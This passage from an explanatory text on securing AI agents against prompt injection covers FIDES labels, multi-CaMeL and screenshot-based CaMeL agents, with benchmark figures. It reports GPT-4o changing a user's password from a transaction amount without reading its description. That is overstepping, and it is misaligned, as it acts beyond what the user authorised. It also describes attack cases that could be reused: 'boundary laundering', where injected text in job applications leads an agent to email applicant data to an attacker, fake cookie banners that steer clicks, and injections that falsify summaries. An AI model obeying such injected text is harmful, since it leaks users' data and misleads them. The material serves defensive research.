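Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, which lets the planning model see more. The model plans one step at a time and reads trusted results directly. When a result contains data with a worse label than the conversation so far, FIDES stores that data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model might see an email's date, for example, but only a placeholder for its message.

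The model can pass the variable to a tool, query a quarantined model about it, or open it. Opening it makes the whole conversation untrusted, and the rules then block sensitive actions for the rest of the task. A rule for sending messages can require a trusted recipient but allow untrusted contents.

FIDES can also limit how much information a quarantined model returns. A choice among *k* options carries at most log₂ *k* bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit and a choice from 200 known suppliers at most about 7.6. A free choice of an eight-digit account number can carry about 26.6 bits, enough to name any account the attacker wants. A company might allow a payment to depend on the choice of supplier, because it already knows all 200 possible accounts.

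Willison describes a similar design for an assistant that finds this month's invoices and sends them to the accounting department. A separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is relevant. Hidden text in a file could still make that output wrong, but it could not supply a new recipient.

The formal guarantee in FIDES covers direct flows of secret data, but not what an outsider can work out from the assistant's behaviour. If an assistant emails a client only when a confidential budget exceeds a certain amount, receiving the email tells the client something about the budget. Preventing this would mean forbidding almost any visible action after the assistant has read something secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

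### Security and finished tasks in FIDES

Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with an ordinary planner on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o. They counted successful injections by hand because the benchmark misjudged some cases. The table also gives the percentage of user tasks completed when there was no attack:

| System | Successful injections | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
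| Ordinary planner, no rules | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary planner with label rules | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no rules | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with label rules | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The rules stopped every injection that the researchers counted, even with the ordinary planner. With the rules in force, FIDES completed 50% of tasks on a simple average of the four environments, compared with 42% for the ordinary planner. The undefended planner completed 84%, so even with FIDES, the rules reduced the share of tasks completed by about a third of all tasks.

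Costa and colleagues call the loss modest, which fits the results with OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, better than those with GPT-4o. With o1, FIDES led the ordinary planner by 16 percentage points when both followed the rules. With the rules off, it was only 6.3 points behind. GPT-4o often confused variable names or opened data it did not need, while o1 used the system better.

A better model would not recover all the lost tasks. In 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, the assistant's next step depends on what it reads. Many banking tasks ask it to read a file and follow its instructions, as when a clerk asks it to pay a bill. Reading the file marks the conversation as untrusted, which blocks the payment. The researchers treat these failures as intended because their general rules did not examine the details of a payment. To allow such tasks, a company would have to add its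 own rule, such as requiring the payment to match the supplier list.

A model can also make a poor decision using only data labelled as trusted. In one task, the user wanted a password changed if there had been a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction descriptions but showed the amounts. GPT-4o decided that a large amount was suspicious and changed the password without reading the description. This broke no rule because the model had used only trusted data.

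### Labels lost between agents

A label can disappear when one part of a system passes text to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The user asked the main agent to send Julie a Slack message summarizing job applications. A database agent fetched the applications, which included an injected instruction to email them to an outside address. Both agents treated the text as untrusted data, and neither changed its plan.

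The main agent then put the summary into an ordinary sentence and sent it to a third agent that handled messages. That agent treated the whole sentence as its user's instruction. Its privileged model read the injected text, added an email step and sent the applicants' details to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. The same thing happens when an application passes a transcript or an OCR result to the next program as a plain message.

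Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each call between agents into an instruction and data. The interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instruction. The data keeps its labels, and the receiving agent's privileged model cannot read it. For Julie's message, the instruction would be only to send the supplied content to the supplied recipient.

In the 949 tests on each model, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately and zero with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past separate CaMeL agents used boundary laundering. On the professional tasks, multi-CaMeL reduced the completion rate by a further 3.2 points on average, or 0.85 points for the two strongest models. The tests used fixed attacks and no policies on data, so they mainly confirm that outside text could not add steps to a plan. They do not measure protection against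 a false account number in a legitimate payment.

### Screenshots and the wrong branch

Planning before reading is harder when the assistant works from screenshots, because an assistant that controls a mouse has to find the right button first, while one with a payment tool can call it by name. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a program with branches for everything it expected might appear, such as a cookie notice or a login page. A quarantined vision-language model then looked at the screen and reported which case applied. The programs averaged 213 lines, compared with 52 for AgentDojo tasks.

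Of 109 computer tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without the defence, the protected system completed 31 (28%) on the first attempt and 62 (57%) when it had five attempts. The five-attempt figure assumes someone can pick out the successful attempt, which may be difficult if a failed one has already sent an email. The protected system used 1.9 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. A version based on FIDES achieved similar results but used almost 30 times as many, because it called the planner again at every step.

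An attacker could influence which branch these programs took but could not add steps to them. Foerster and colleagues call this attack branch steering, and they demonstrated it by putting a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The program already contained a step to close cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and opened the attacker's page. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code stopped the attack on simple banners but not on more elaborate ones. Faint changes to the pixels of an advertisement also defeated a check by a second model.

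Label-based policies are hard to apply to clicks. A rule can restrict the recipient of a payment, but a click specifies only a position on the screen, and clicking the same position may close a notice on one page and confirm a purchase on another. Foerster and colleagues suggest translating clicks into meaningful actions so that rules can apply, but leave this for later work.

### When everything becomes untrusted

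Because one untrusted input makes the result untrusted, more data tends to be labeled untrusted as a task continues. An assistant that reads one outside email in the morning could lose permission to send messages for the rest of the day. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the general problem label explosion. Once every piece of data carries every label, the labels no longer help distinguish one action from another.

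The paper suggests labels that estimate how much each source influenced a result, instead of recording only whether it did. That would let more tasks continue, but an estimate can be wrong, and an attacker needs only a small influence to change an account number. The paper also suggests relaxing the rules for material with a verified author, such as signed technical documentation. A supplier could likewise sign its invoices. The signature would show that nobody had altered the file after signing, but the converted text could still differ from the page.

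Other researchers try to trace influence more precisely. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes Agent-Sentry, which checks whether untrusted sources influenced the sensitive details of a tool call. NeuroTaint, from *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), looks for text that an agent copied from a source and for the source's less direct effects on the agent's decisions. It examines records after the agent has finished, so it could help a company find out how a false payment happened but could not have prevented it.

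### False answers that break no rule

Labels restrict actions, so they may not stop an attack that only falsifies a summary. Costa and colleagues describe an email that makes the quarantined model return an empty summary, which the assistant then sends to the right person as planned. Their count of zero injections excludes attacks that changed only the text of an answer. It also excludes cases where AgentDojo had counted a blocked action as a success and cases where the rules allowed the action.

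One injection in *CapLite*, placed in a travel review, asked only for a particular sentence in the final answer. *CapLite* took no harmful action, but the injection still affected its answer. If the user then books a hotel because of that sentence, no tool rule can prevent the booking.

An application can at least show where important facts came from. A clerk who reads "account number from the supplier's PDF, different from the number on file" has a reason to call the supplier. But if the conversion omits a discount, the application has nothing to label, because the text never reached the model.

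### What to ask the user, and how often

When a rule blocks an action, the application can refuse it or ask the user to approve it. Asking allows more tasks to be completed, but each approval can let an attack through. Costa and colleagues warn that frequent requests lead to fatigue and that attackers can trick people into approving. Willison makes the same argument and mentions Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. Neither source measures how often people approve harmful actions, so the concern rests on general experience with security warnings.

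Labels can reduce how often an assistant asks a clerk to confirm a payment. At a company with 200 invoices a month, an assistant that asks about every payment would ask 200 times. If 194 of the account numbers match the supplier list, an assistant using a rule based on labels would ask about six. The clerk is more likely to read six questions carefully, particularly if each one shows both account numbers and their sources.

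The advantage disappears if most of the labels are untrusted and few values have a trusted record to match. Nearly every action would then need approval, and the clerk would again have to answer 200 questions. The company could allow small payments without asking, but an attacker could keep each payment below the limit. For large payments to new accounts, it could require a second employee to confirm the details by calling a number from the company's own records. That check would not depend on the PDF, its converted text or the assistant's summary.
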